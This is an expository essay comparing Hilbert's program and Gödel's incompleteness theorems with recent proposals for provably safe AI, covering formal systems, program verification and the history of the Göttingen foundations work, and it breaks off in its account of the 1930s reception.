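# What the collapse of Hilbert's program suggests about provably safe AI

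## Formal systems, proofs and guarantees

In the early 1920s, the German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) proposed a plan, known as Hilbert's program, to give mathematics a secure foundation. Mathematicians would write all of mathematics in an exact symbolic language, then prove by elementary methods that the rules of that language never lead to a contradiction. Most logicians hold that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, ended the plan in that form. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed a similar plan for artificial intelligence, in which developers would prove mathematically that a system is safe instead of relying on testing alone. Both plans rest on a few ideas from logic, which a small example can introduce.

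### A formal system in miniature

A formal system is a language together with axioms and rules of inference, all so explicit that a machine can check any proof in it. Take a language in which every statement is a row of strokes followed by the word "odd" or the word "even". Give it two axioms and one rule:

- Axiom 1: `| odd`
- Axiom 2: `|| even`
- Rule: from any line, derive the line that has two more strokes and the same word.

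A derivation, or formal proof, is a list in which every line either is an axiom or follows from an earlier line by the rule. This one has three lines:

```
1.   | odd         axiom 1
2.   ||| odd       rule, from line 1
3.   ||||| odd     rule, from line 2
```

The last line is a theorem of the system. Anyone who can count strokes can check the derivation without knowing what "odd" means, and so can a very simple program. Proof checking involves nothing more than this, so the check is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician, a lucky guesser or a computer program whose workings nobody understands.

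A system is consistent if no statement and its negation can both be derived in it. If we treat "even" as the negation of "odd", a contradiction would be a single row of strokes with one derivation ending in "odd" and another ending in "even". No such row exists, because every "odd" theorem starts from one stroke and grows by pairs, while every "even" theorem starts from two strokes and grows by pairs. Removing the added pairs from any row leaves either one stroke or two, never both. This is an argument about the system rather than a derivation in it, and it covers infinitely many derivations while referring only to finite rows of signs. Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of all mathematics with an argument of this kind.

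A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it can derive the statement or its negation. The stroke system is complete, since removing strokes in pairs reduces every row to one of the two axioms. Without axiom 2 it would be incomplete, because it could derive neither `|||| even` nor `|||| odd`. Restoring the axiom makes it complete again. Gödel discovered that adding axioms never makes a system with a modest amount of arithmetic complete, so long as the system stays consistent and a machine can still recognise which statements are axioms.

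A system is decidable if some mechanical procedure can take any statement and always stop with the right answer about whether it is a theorem. For the stroke system, the procedure is to remove pairs and look at what remains. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns his students not to confuse this with proof checking. A proof checker is given every line of a proof, while a decision procedure is given only the last line and has to determine whether any proof leads to it. A machine can generate every possible list of lines, shortest first, and check each one. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise the search may go on for ever. In a system that is both consistent and complete, the search always ends, because a proof of either the statement or its negation must turn up. Some theories of real interest are decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's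 *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives as examples the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers, which has both.

Soundness, unlike these properties, concerns truth. A system or a checker is sound if whatever it certifies is true of the thing modelled. The stroke system is sound when read as a theory of numbers. Swapping the two words in its axioms, to give `| even` and `|| odd`, produces a system that is just as consistent, complete and decidable, but whose theorems are all false. Somebody has to compare the axioms with actual numbers to discover this, because it can't be seen from the symbols alone. The mathematician Hermann Weyl raised the same worry about Hilbert's project in 1925. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, Weyl observed that Hilbert was out to "secure not truth, but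 the consistency of analysis", and asked why anyone should take consistency as a reason to believe analysis is true.

### Verifying a program

Formal proofs can be about computer programs as well as numbers. Verifying a program requires a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program should achieve, and a model of the machine, which is a set of axioms for what each instruction does. The proof shows that the program meets the specification on any machine that fits the model.

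The computer scientist Tony Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out a notation for such proofs that is still the standard starting point. Hoare wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, then R will be true when Q finishes. The worked example in the paper divides one whole number, x, by another, y, through repeated subtraction, and leaves a quotient q and a remainder r:

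```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := 1 + q
```

The sign `:=` means "takes the value of", and the last two lines repeat as long as y is no greater than r. With x = 17 and y = 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The specification is that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y at the end.

The proof relies on the equation x = r + y × q, which holds each time the program reaches the top of the loop. It holds after the first two lines because x = x + y × 0. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Since (r − y) + y × (1 + q) = r + y × q, the equation still holds after any number of passes. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, which is the other half of the specification. Hoare's fully formal version has twelve lines, each of which a machine can check. The proof covers every choice of x and y, which no amount of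 testing could do.

The twelve-line proof does not cover everything a user might care about. If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 from r forever. The theorem is still correct, because it concerns only what is true if the program finishes. The proof also doesn't refer to any particular computer. A real machine has a largest integer, and Hoare described three things that could happen when a program tries to exceed it: the program never completes the operation, the result stays at the maximum, or the result wraps round to zero. Hoare's arithmetical axioms hold in all three cases, but many other proofs depend on which one the machine follows. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, and the circuits must also respect the axioms. Finally, the proof doesn't establish whether the specification captures what the user wanted.

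Experts have overlooked differences between the mathematical model used in a proof and the machine that runs the program. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* gave a version of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The book included a proof of correctness, and Bentley also tested the program, but the software engineer Joshua Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that it contained a bug. The program finds the middle of the list by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. Bentley's reasoning was correct for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but on a machine with 32-bit integers a large enough sum overflows and becomes negative. The bug went unnoticed for two decades because it affects only lists of roughly a billion entries or more. Bloch had put the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained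 for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

A gap between the specification and the intention is even easier to produce. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover. Its beginner's guide uses a program that should return the absolute value of a number (5 for both 5 and −5). If the programmer specifies only that the result is never negative, Dafny proves that the intended program meets this specification, but it would also prove this of a program that always returns 0. Both proofs are correct. The remedy is to specify also that the result equals either the input or the input with its sign reversed. Even then, the theorem is about mathematical integers. In Java, the absolute value of the most negative integer is itself negative, because the matching positive number does not fit in the format. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a change request for Java, calls this "surprising,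 but true" and adds a separate method that raises an error in that one case.

Large verified systems come with a list of assumptions that their proofs do not check. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a machine-checked proof that extends down to the program code. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what that proof takes for granted, including the correctness of some 340 lines of hand-written low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that behaves as the model predicts. seL4's developers also assume that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, but they think problems are much more likely to come from the hardware assumptions and the unverified code.

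### Two plans of similar shape

Hilbert wanted to preserve mathematical reasoning about infinite collections. Critics such as the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer objected that this reasoning treated the collections as if they were complete. Hilbert proposed to write the reasoning out unchanged in a formal system, where even a proof about infinite objects is a finite arrangement of signs. He would then show that no such arrangement ends in a contradiction, using only finitary reasoning, the elementary reasoning about finite, surveyable objects that he took to need no justification. The logician Richard Zach (2026), in *Hilbert’s Program and Infinity*, describes the strategy as eliminating the infinite from formalized proofs. Had it worked, mathematicians could have used infinite sets freely, knowing that any numerical result they reached that way would agree with direct calculation.

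Advocates of provably safe AI start from the fact that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a component that establishes, by a proof or by a bound on the probability of failure, that the system's effects stay acceptable. A year earlier, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued for a stricter version in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They say people can require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. Checking the proof takes little computation, and the result does not depend on the AI's goals. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code would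 be enough for a proof checker, and people would have to understand that code but not the AI or the proof.

Hilbert's program and the plan for provably safe AI both use a small, trusted method to justify relying on a powerful method that people do not trust. Hilbert wanted to justify reasoning about the infinite by finitary reasoning, and the newer plan would use a short program to check an AI's output. Neither plan requires anyone to understand the powerful method from the inside. Hilbert did not have to settle what infinite sets are, and the user of a proof checker does not have to know what goes on in a neural network. The plans differ in scope, since Hilbert sought a single proof about every derivation a system allows, while a checker handles one proof at a time. They also differ in subject matter. Hilbert's proof was to be about signs on paper, but an AI system acts on people and machines,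 which a proof can cover only through a mathematical description of them.

### Three kinds of limit

Projects of this kind can fall short for different reasons. One is a technical limit, which is a theorem or measured cost that shows a method cannot deliver the required proof. For example, someone might try to prove that only one combination opens a padlock with ten dials by testing all ten billion combinations, but at one a second this would take more than three hundred years. Part of assessing each historical or current case is therefore finding out whether such a theorem or cost stood in the way, and exactly which method it ruled out.

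In a conceptual limit, a proof is possible, but it doesn't establish what people wanted to know, because the formal statement fails to capture it. Similarly, a signed delivery slip proves that a parcel reached an address, but not that the person who ordered it has it. Bentley's binary search and the program that always returns 0 are both examples of this limit. We can assess a case by comparing what its theorem literally stated with what people hoped to learn.

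A project meets an institutional limit when it stops or changes because of staff, money, time or a lack of coordination among the people doing the work. The residents of a private road may all agree that it needs resurfacing and have a fair quote from a builder, yet still be driving over the potholes ten years later because nobody collected the money. Identifying this kind of limit requires asking who was paying for the work, who was doing it, and what became of them.

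Proofs can be too expensive for technical or institutional reasons. Hoare expected in 1969 that proofs of substantial programs would remain rare until much more powerful techniques were available, which is a claim about a technical limit. If the techniques exist but a company decides that a proof is not worth a year of its engineers' time, the limit is institutional. An outside observer who sees only that a program has no proof can't tell which limit applies.

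## Hilbert's program in Göttingen, 1917 to 1930

### Geometry, paradoxes and the quarrel over infinity

Hilbert's interest in consistency began with geometry. In *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), he gave axioms for points, lines and planes, and interpreted them as statements about real numbers. A point becomes a pair of numbers and a line becomes an equation, so any contradiction in the geometry would also be a contradiction in analysis, the theory of the real numbers. This showed that the geometry was consistent if analysis was. Hilbert then wanted a direct proof that analysis was consistent, one that did not depend on another theory. He made this the second of the 23 problems that accompanied his 1900 address to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris.

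Mathematicians had begun to define the real numbers using Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, which turned out to allow contradictions. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Frege's system for deriving arithmetic from logic allowed such a set, so it was inconsistent. The historian David Rowe recounts in *Brouwer and Hausdorff* that when Frege told Hilbert about the paradox, Hilbert answered that his Göttingen colleague Ernst Zermelo had found it three or four years earlier.

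Hilbert sketched a direct consistency proof in 1904 for five simple axioms about whole numbers. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré objected that the proof was circular because it used mathematical induction, the principle that a property holds for every whole number if it holds for the first and passes from each number to the next. Hilbert also lacked a precise enough logical language. Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* lists these among the reasons he turned to other parts of mathematics and to physics. He returned to foundations in 1917 and hired the logician Paul Bernays as his assistant. By then, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* had supplied a suitable language.

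Meanwhile Brouwer had concluded that much ordinary reasoning about the infinite was illegitimate. His main target was the law of excluded middle, which states that every statement is either true or false. He held, for example, that if nobody has found a certain pattern in the decimal digits of π or proved that it cannot occur, nobody is yet entitled to assert that it either occurs or does not. Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, took Brouwer's side in a 1921 essay that announced a "new foundational crisis" and hailed Brouwer as the revolution. Weyl had privately described the essay to Brouwer as a "propaganda pamphlet". In Hamburg that summer, Hilbert replied that Brouwer was not the revolution but "only a repetition, with the old tools, of an attempted coup".

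Wilfried Sieg (2014), in *Hilbert's Programs*, argues that Hilbert developed his program in stages, and that it is too simple to say he invented it to put down this revolt. The notes for Hilbert's lecture courses from 1917 to 1922, which Bernays helped to prepare, show him starting close to Russell's view that mathematics is part of logic, then trying a radical constructivism, and only then reaching the finitary standpoint. The dates support Sieg, since Hilbert had posed the consistency problem and sketched a direct proof before Brouwer published anything on the subject. Rowe doubts that there was much of a crisis, because very few mathematicians thought their subject was in disarray. The critics did, however, influence the kind of proof Hilbert wanted. To answer people who distrusted reasoning about the infinite, he needed a consistency proof that did not use it.

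### A proof about proofs

Hilbert's program aimed to formalize classical mathematics, including analysis and set theory, and then prove the resulting systems consistent by finitary reasoning. Hilbert and his colleagues started with very simple systems. *The Practice of Finitism* (Zach 2001) describes one from Hilbert's lectures of summer 1920, with four axioms about equality and adding 1. Hilbert proved that a + 1 = 1 could not be derived from these axioms, but the system was too weak to derive even a = a. Within three years he had a handwritten plan to proceed in stages from elementary calculation through number theory to analysis and set theory, proving each stage consistent before starting the next.

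The lectures of 1921–22 contain the pattern for these proofs. Suppose a derivation ends in 0 ≠ 0. Hilbert first copies parts of it so that each line serves only one later step. He then replaces the variables with particular numbers and works out every sum, which leaves only equations and inequalities between numerals, joined by words such as "not" and "if". Anyone can tell whether such a line is correct by comparing the numerals. The axioms are correct, and the rule of inference leads from correct lines only to correct lines, so the last line would have to be correct too. But 0 ≠ 0 is incorrect, so the derivation cannot exist. The same kind of argument showed the stroke system to be consistent.

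### What counts as finitary

Hilbert's basic example of finitary objects was rows of strokes. Joining `||` to `|||` gives the same row as joining `|||` to `||`, and this is all that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means to a finitist. A finitist may define functions by recursion, working out each value from the one before it, as when we multiply by adding repeatedly. A finitist can also assert that there is a prime between two given numbers, since this only abbreviates a finite list of cases.

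A finitist can assert that 1 + n = n + 1, but means only that the equation will hold for any number somebody produces. The opposite claim, that the equation fails for some number, has no finitary meaning because ruling it out would take an endless search. Hilbert wrote in 1928 that "one cannot, after all, try out all numbers."

The consistency of a formal system is a general claim of the kind that finitary reasoning allows. It means that no list of formulas anyone produces will be a derivation of a contradiction. Formulas are rows of signs, just as numerals are, so Hilbert could hope to prove the claim by finitary means.

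Hilbert gave examples of finitary methods but never defined their exact limits, and philosophers still disagree about them. William Tait's widely accepted answer is that finitary methods are those of primitive recursive arithmetic, which allows functions defined by recursion, and induction for statements that do not contain "all" or "there is". Charles Parsons thinks that Hilbert's appeal to intuition does not justify even exponentiation, while Georg Kreisel's analysis allows more than Tait's. Zach (2001), in *Hilbert's Finitism*, argues that Tait's answer cannot have been Hilbert's own, because Hilbert's group accepted proofs that went beyond primitive recursive arithmetic. The disagreement affects how we judge the program, because a theorem can show that finitary methods are too weak only if we know which methods are finitary.

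### Why consistency was worth proving

Hilbert called a statement real if a calculation can settle it, such as 7 + 5 = 12. Some scholars also count general claims whose instances can be checked, such as 1 + n = n + 1. Ideal statements refer to an infinite totality, for example "either every number has this property or some number lacks it". Hilbert compared them to imaginary numbers. The standard formula for solving x³ = 15x + 4 uses the imaginary number √−121 but gives x = 4, which anyone can check is a solution. Hilbert thought ideal statements could similarly shorten and simplify proofs of real ones, provided that adding them never produced a contradiction.

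The stroke system with its two words swapped seems to confirm Weyl's objection that consistency is no reason to believe a theory. In 1928, Hilbert gave an argument that answers the objection for one important class of statements.

Let f be a function that anyone can compute, and let T be a formal system that can reproduce every such computation. Suppose a mathematician uses ideal statements to derive "for all n, f(n) = 0" in T. Could f(n) still be nonzero for some n?

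1. Suppose there is one, say f(7) = 3.
2. The computation of f(7) has finitely many steps, and T can reproduce them, so f(7) ≠ 0 is a theorem of T.
3. The general theorem has f(7) = 0 as an instance, so this is also a theorem of T.
4. T is therefore inconsistent.

If T is consistent, there is no counterexample.

Fermat's last theorem has this form. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ when k is a whole number greater than 2. We can number all the possible choices of a, b, c and k, and let f(n) be 1 if the nth choice satisfies the equation and 0 if it does not. Suppose somebody derives the theorem in T using infinite sets. If four numbers did satisfy the equation, somebody could write out the multiplications as a second derivation in T, and the two derivations would give a contradiction. A finitary proof that T is consistent rules this out, so a finitist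 can accept the theorem without believing in infinite sets or even understanding the first derivation.

A single consistency proof would justify every theorem of this form proved in T. T would then be conservative over finitary mathematics for such statements, meaning that finitary reasoning could also establish any of them that T proves. Zach notes that Hilbert never clearly stated this as an aim. Bernays pointed out the connection in a textbook in the 1930s, and Kreisel later made it the standard way to read the program.

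The argument does not apply to the swapped stroke system, which gets its computations wrong. It also doesn't cover claims that something exists. Suppose T proves that f(n) = 0 for some n, when f(n) is never 0. T can also prove f(0) ≠ 0, f(1) ≠ 0 and so on, but no finite number of these results contradicts the claim that such an n exists. A system can therefore be consistent and still prove that a number exists when it does not. Hilbert's consistency proof would have justified confidence in the real consequences of ideal mathematics, but it would not have shown that ideal mathematics is true.

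### Epsilon substitution

The proofs of 1921–22 worked for systems without the words "all" and "there is". To deal with these words, Hilbert and Bernays introduced a new symbol, ε (epsilon). If A(x) is a statement about x, then εx A(x) stands for some number that makes A true, if there is one, and for any number at all if there isn't. "There is an x such that A(x)" then becomes A(εx A(x)). The symbol needs one main axiom:

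A(t) → A(εx A(x))

In words, if A is true of some number t, it is true of the number that ε picks out. In his early lectures Hilbert had ε pick out a counterexample instead. His example was the statement "a is corrupt", for which ε picks out Aristides, an Athenian statesman famous for his honesty, because if even Aristides is corrupt then everybody is.

The substitution method removes ε from a derivation by replacing each ε-term with an ordinary number. For example, let A(x) be "x × x is greater than 7", and write e for εx A(x). Suppose a derivation of 0 = 1 uses the axiom for ε just once, in the form A(5) → A(e).

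1. Replace e with 0 throughout. The axiom becomes "if 25 is greater than 7, then 0 is greater than 7", which is false.
2. The failure shows that 5 makes A true. Test the numbers from 1 up to 5 and keep the first that works. The squares of 1 and 2 are too small, but 3 × 3 = 9, so the new value is 3.
3. Replace e with 3 throughout. The axiom becomes "if 25 is greater than 7, then 9 is greater than 7", which is true.

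Every line of the derivation is now about particular numbers, and all its starting points are true. Its last line should therefore be true as well, but that line is 0 = 1, which is false, so no such derivation exists. Taking the smallest number that works also deals with induction, which Hilbert expressed as an axiom that ε always gives the smallest such number.

The method becomes much harder when one ε-term contains another. Suppose the derivation also contains a term d, the smallest number whose square is greater than e + 15. If e changes from 0 to 3, the right value for d changes from 4 to 5. In a long derivation, correcting one term can make many others wrong, so the procedure has to discard values and search for them again, and someone has to prove that it eventually stops.

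The usual way to prove that the procedure always stops is to give each attempt a weight and show that the weight goes down at every step. Whole numbers can go down only finitely many times, but no simple count works as the weight here, because the number of terms left to fix can go up. A weight can also be a pair of whole numbers, for example, ordered by the first number with the second used only to break ties, so (1, 1000) comes below (2, 1). A descending series of pairs can be very long, but it must end, because the first number can fall only finitely often and the second can fall only finitely often in between. Arithmetic needs much more complicated weights than pairs. Zach observes that the infinite can return to a consistency proof at this point. The procedure handles only finite objects, but the proof that it always stops may need reasoning that is not finitary.

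### What the Göttingen group had proved

Wilhelm Ackermann, one of Hilbert's doctoral students, attempted the general case in his 1924 dissertation, which contained two consistency proofs. One was for a form of recursive arithmetic without ε, and used weights from an ordering far longer than the ordering of pairs. The other, which was wrong, applied epsilon substitution to a much stronger system meant to include analysis. Hilbert nevertheless wrote in a letter of recommendation that Ackermann had used only finite methods to show "in the most general case" that using the words "all" and "there is" was free from contradiction.

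The Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann, who was visiting Göttingen, found a correct proof in 1925 and published it in 1927. It covered a system with ε but without the axiom of induction. Since most general theorems about whole numbers need induction, the proof left out much of number theory. Ackermann used von Neumann's ideas to design a new substitution procedure, which he described to Bernays. Both men believed it proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic with induction and were confident they could extend it to analysis.

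At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna in 1928, Hilbert announced that Ackermann and von Neumann had proved the consistency of number theory. He said the proof for analysis was also finished, apart from one "elementary finiteness theorem that is purely arithmetical". But early in 1931, after Gödel's theorems had given mathematicians reason to recheck the work, von Neumann found a counterexample to Ackermann's new procedure. So when the group was most confident, it had proved the consistency of several restricted systems, but not of ordinary arithmetic.

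Hilbert's methods could not have revealed this mistake, because the consistency proofs were ordinary mathematical arguments in German, and nobody had written them as formal derivations that a machine could check. Checking them depended on the judgement of a few experts, who all wanted the proofs to be right.

### Hilbert's authority and the *Mathematische Annalen*

Hilbert was 55 and one of the most influential mathematicians in the world when he returned to foundations. He was also editor-in-chief of the *Mathematische Annalen*, long the leading mathematics journal in Germany. He set the program's aims and gave the public addresses, while younger men did much of the technical work. Bernays helped write the lecture courses, and in 1918 he submitted a thesis that proved an important part of logic complete. Zach concludes from unpublished papers that Bernays contributed much more than people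 usually acknowledge. Ackermann took on the hardest consistency proofs. In 1927 he chose to become a high-school teacher rather than pursue an academic career, but he continued to publish.

Hilbert had once been on warm terms with Brouwer. He recommended Brouwer for a chair in Amsterdam in 1912, brought him onto the journal's editorial board and offered him a chair in Göttingen in 1919. Their relations then cooled, partly because of politics. After the First World War, the Allied countries organised a boycott of German scientists. Brouwer, who was Dutch, opposed it so strongly that in 1928 he urged German mathematicians to stay away from the Bologna congress, where he thought the organisers would treat them as second-rate participants. Hilbert led a large German delegation there anyway.

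By this time Hilbert had been seriously ill with pernicious anaemia for three years, and he feared that Brouwer would take control of the journal after Hilbert died. In October 1928 he wrote to Brouwer to remove him from the board, citing "the incompatibility of our views on fundamental matters". Ten days earlier he had written to Albert Einstein, one of the journal's chief editors, and given different reasons. In that letter, which Dirk van Dalen quotes in *The War of the Frogs and the Mice*, Hilbert complained that Brouwer had insulted him over Bologna and was hostile to friendly foreign mathematicians, and said he wanted to keep the journal based in Göttingen.

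Einstein refused to support the dismissal and called the affair a war of the frogs and the mice, after an ancient Greek parody of epic poetry. A law professor advised that Hilbert's letter had no legal force, so in December Hilbert's allies and the publisher, Ferdinand Springer, dissolved the whole board and formed a smaller one without Brouwer.

Historians disagree about how much the dispute had to do with the foundations of mathematics. Rowe thinks it had very little to do with them and describes a power struggle sharpened by German politics and the old rivalry between mathematicians in Göttingen and Berlin. Van Dalen and Remmert (2007), in *Ce périodique foncièrement international*, count the foundational disagreement as one of at least three causes. Hilbert's letter to Einstein fits Rowe's account better, since none of its complaints is about Brouwer's mathematics. The dispute still had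 a large effect on mathematics. Brouwer withdrew and published little in the 1930s, and van Dalen estimates that constructive mathematics took some forty years to recover. Institutional action had curbed the main opponent of Hilbert's program, but nobody had refuted his views, and Hilbert was no closer to a consistency proof for arithmetic.

Hilbert retired in 1930. He had maintained since 1900 that every mathematical problem has a solution, and in September he ended an address in Königsberg with the words "We must know, we will know." That month, at a conference in the same city, the 24-year-old Gödel announced the first of his incompleteness theorems. He had found it while trying to prove that analysis is consistent, which was part of Hilbert's program. Von Neumann was in the audience and immediately understood its implications for the work in Göttingen.

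## Gödel's incompleteness theorems and what they ruled out

### The two theorems

Gödel's 1931 paper dealt with a variant of the system in *Principia Mathematica* and with certain extensions of it. Later logicians found that the argument needs much less. The modern version of the first theorem includes an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936, and it has three hypotheses about a formal system F:

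- F is effectively axiomatized, which means that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given statement is an axiom.
- F is consistent.
- F contains a little arithmetic. Seven axioms about adding 1, addition and multiplication are enough, without induction. Logicians call this system Robinson arithmetic.

Under these conditions, F's language contains a statement that F can neither prove nor disprove. The second theorem requires F to include somewhat more arithmetic, roughly the primitive recursive arithmetic that Tait identified with finitary reasoning. It states that F cannot prove the formula that expresses F's consistency.

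The first theorem fails if we drop any one of its hypotheses. If we take every true statement about whole numbers as an axiom, the system is consistent and complete, but no machine can recognise its axioms. An inconsistent system is complete because it derives everything. The theory of addition without multiplication is complete, but it contains too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the first theorem does not show that any truth is unprovable in every system. A true statement that F cannot prove can be added to F as an axiom. The larger system then proves that statement in one line, but there is another truth that it cannot prove.

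### Turning formulas into numbers

Gödel's proof starts by giving every formula a code number. For example, we can assign 1 to the sign "0", 2 to the sign for adding 1, and 3 to "=". To code a formula, we raise the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on to the values of its signs, in order, and multiply the results. The formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. We can recover the formula by factoring 270, since a number has only one prime factorization. A derivation is a list of formulas, so it can have a code number too.

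Questions about derivations then become questions about numbers. The arithmetical relation Prf(x, y) holds when x is the code of a derivation of the formula with code y. Because proof checking is mechanical, for any two given numbers F derives either that the relation holds or that it fails, whichever is true.

The formula Prov(y) stands for "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)", which expresses that the formula with code y is a theorem of F. F can prove Prov(y) whenever it is true, because the derivation supplies the x. When Prov(y) is false, F may be unable to disprove it, because no finite calculation rules out every candidate for x.

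### The diagonal sentence

Gödel next needed a statement that is true exactly when F cannot derive it. Nobody can simply write the statement's own code number inside it, because putting the number in changes the statement and therefore the code. Gödel solved this with a substitution:

1. If n is the code of a formula containing the variable x, let sub(n) be the code of the statement we get by replacing x with the number n. This is a mechanical calculation, which F can reproduce.
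2. Let B(x) be the formula "not Prov(sub(x))", and let b be its code.
3. Let G be the statement B(b), which is "not Prov(sub(b))".
4. By the definition in step 1, sub(b) is the code of the statement we get by replacing x with b in B(x). That statement is G.

F can therefore derive that G is equivalent to "not Prov(g)", where g is the code of G. The proof uses only this equivalence between two statements of arithmetic, although popular accounts describe G as a sentence that refers to itself.

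Suppose F derives G. The derivation has a code number, so F also derives Prov(g). F then derives the negation of G by the equivalence, so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not derive G.

Suppose instead that F derives the negation of G, and so derives Prov(g). No number is the code of a derivation of G, and F can prove this for each number individually. F would then prove that such a code exists while disproving every candidate. A consistent system can do this, as Hilbert's argument about real statements showed, so Gödel had to assume a property stronger than consistency that excludes it. Rosser removed this assumption by using a different sentence, roughly equivalent to "for every derivation of this sentence, there is a derivation of its negation with a smaller code".

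G is true exactly when F cannot derive it. If F is consistent, it cannot derive G, so G is true. We can know that G is true only if we know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem comes from asking how much of this reasoning F itself can carry out.

### Why the system cannot prove its own consistency

Let Con(F) be the formula "not Prov(k)", where k is the code of "0 = 1". Write Prov[A] for "the formula A has a derivation in F". The proof relies on three properties of Prov, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

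1. If F derives A, then F derives Prov[A].
2. F derives "if Prov[A → B] and Prov[A], then Prov[B]".
3. F derives "if Prov[A], then Prov[Prov[A]]".

The third condition means that F can prove the first one about itself. With these conditions, F can reproduce the argument that a consistent F does not derive G:

1. Assume Prov[G]. By the third condition, Prov[Prov[G]].
2. F derives that G implies "not Prov[G]". By the first two conditions, the assumption therefore also gives Prov[not Prov[G]].
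3. So F derives both a statement and its negation. It can then derive anything, including 0 = 1, which means that Con(F) is false.
4. Turning this round, Con(F) implies "not Prov[G]", which is equivalent to G.

F can therefore derive "if Con(F), then G". If it could also derive Con(F), it would derive G, which the first theorem excludes.

Deriving Con(F) in F would not reassure anyone who doubted F, because an inconsistent system derives every statement, including its own consistency. Hilbert wanted a consistency proof that used weaker means than the system in question. But if F cannot derive Con(F), no part of F can either. So if Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system for whole numbers with induction, can reproduce all finitary reasoning, there is no finitary proof that PA is consistent. There is none for analysis or set theory either, because a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction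 in them.

### What Hilbert lost

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem set a technical limit on Hilbert's program by ruling out the finitary consistency proof at its centre. *A Precise Explication of Hilbert's Program* (Simpson, 1998) states this limit exactly by taking a standard system for analysis as the infinitary mathematics and primitive recursive arithmetic as the finitary part. Full success would have meant proving the system for analysis consistent within primitive recursive arithmetic, which the theorem makes impossible. Simpson stresses that the theorem does not show that Hilbert formalized mathematics wrongly, only that he could not reduce all of it to finitary reasoning.

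Kreisel, Parsons and Tait draw the limits of finitary reasoning in different places, but a finitary consistency proof for PA is impossible on all three accounts. Even Kreisel's, the broadest, allows nothing beyond what PA can prove.

Completeness mattered less than consistency. Hilbert believed that every mathematical problem has a solution, and a complete axiom system would have confirmed this. But his justification of ideal mathematics applies to any consistent system that can reproduce basic calculations, even if the system cannot prove or refute every statement.

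The logician Craig Smoryński argued in 1977 that Gödel's first theorem is enough to defeat Hilbert's program. Let S be a system for finitary mathematics and T a system for all of mathematics. The diagonal sentence for S means that no number codes a derivation of that sentence in S. Anyone can check each number by calculation, so Smoryński counts the sentence as a real statement. T can derive it and S cannot, so T is not conservative over S for real statements. This defeats the program only if Hilbert needed conservativity, and Detlefsen later denied that he did.

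The third goal that proved unattainable was solving the decision problem, often called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, which asks for a mechanical procedure that determines whether any given conclusion follows logically from given premises. Zach counts it among Hilbert's main aims in the 1920s, and Bernays, Ackermann and others in Hilbert's circle solved special cases.

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can decide whether any given conclusion follows logically from given premises. Both first had to define a mechanical procedure exactly, which Turing did by describing an idealized computing machine. A modern version of his argument supposes that some procedure H can tell whether any program, given any input, will eventually stop. We can then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given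 its own text. D runs for ever if p stops, and stops if p runs for ever. Given its own text, D would therefore stop exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Turing also showed how to describe a machine in logical premises so that a particular conclusion follows from them exactly if the machine reaches a particular result. A decision procedure for logic would therefore answer questions about machines that no procedure can answer.

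A decision procedure would have helped with consistency, since mathematicians could have used it to check whether 0 = 1 follows from a given list of axioms, but consistency proofs did not require one. The theorem also does not rule out proof checking, or decision procedures for particular subjects such as Tarski's theory of the real numbers.

### The reception, 1930 to 1939

Gödel had only the first theorem at Königsberg, and the logician Torkel Franzén thinks that nobody there except von Neumann grasped the proof at once. Von Neumann soon wrote to Gödel that he had found a consequence of it, that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel had already found this himself and published an abstract in October. Von Neumann took it as certain that the system of *Principia* could reproduce any finitary argument, so he concluded that Hilbert's program had failed and gave it up.

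Gödel was more cautious, and in the 1931 paper he left open the possibility that some finitary proofs cannot be formalized in the systems he had studied. Bernays wrote to him in January 1931 that a finitary consistency proof was impossible if von Neumann's assumption was right, but that he regarded this "in no way as settled". Sieg's study *In the Shadow of Incompleteness* describes the same division, with von Neumann and the French logician Jacques Herbrand on one side and Gödel and Bernays on the other.

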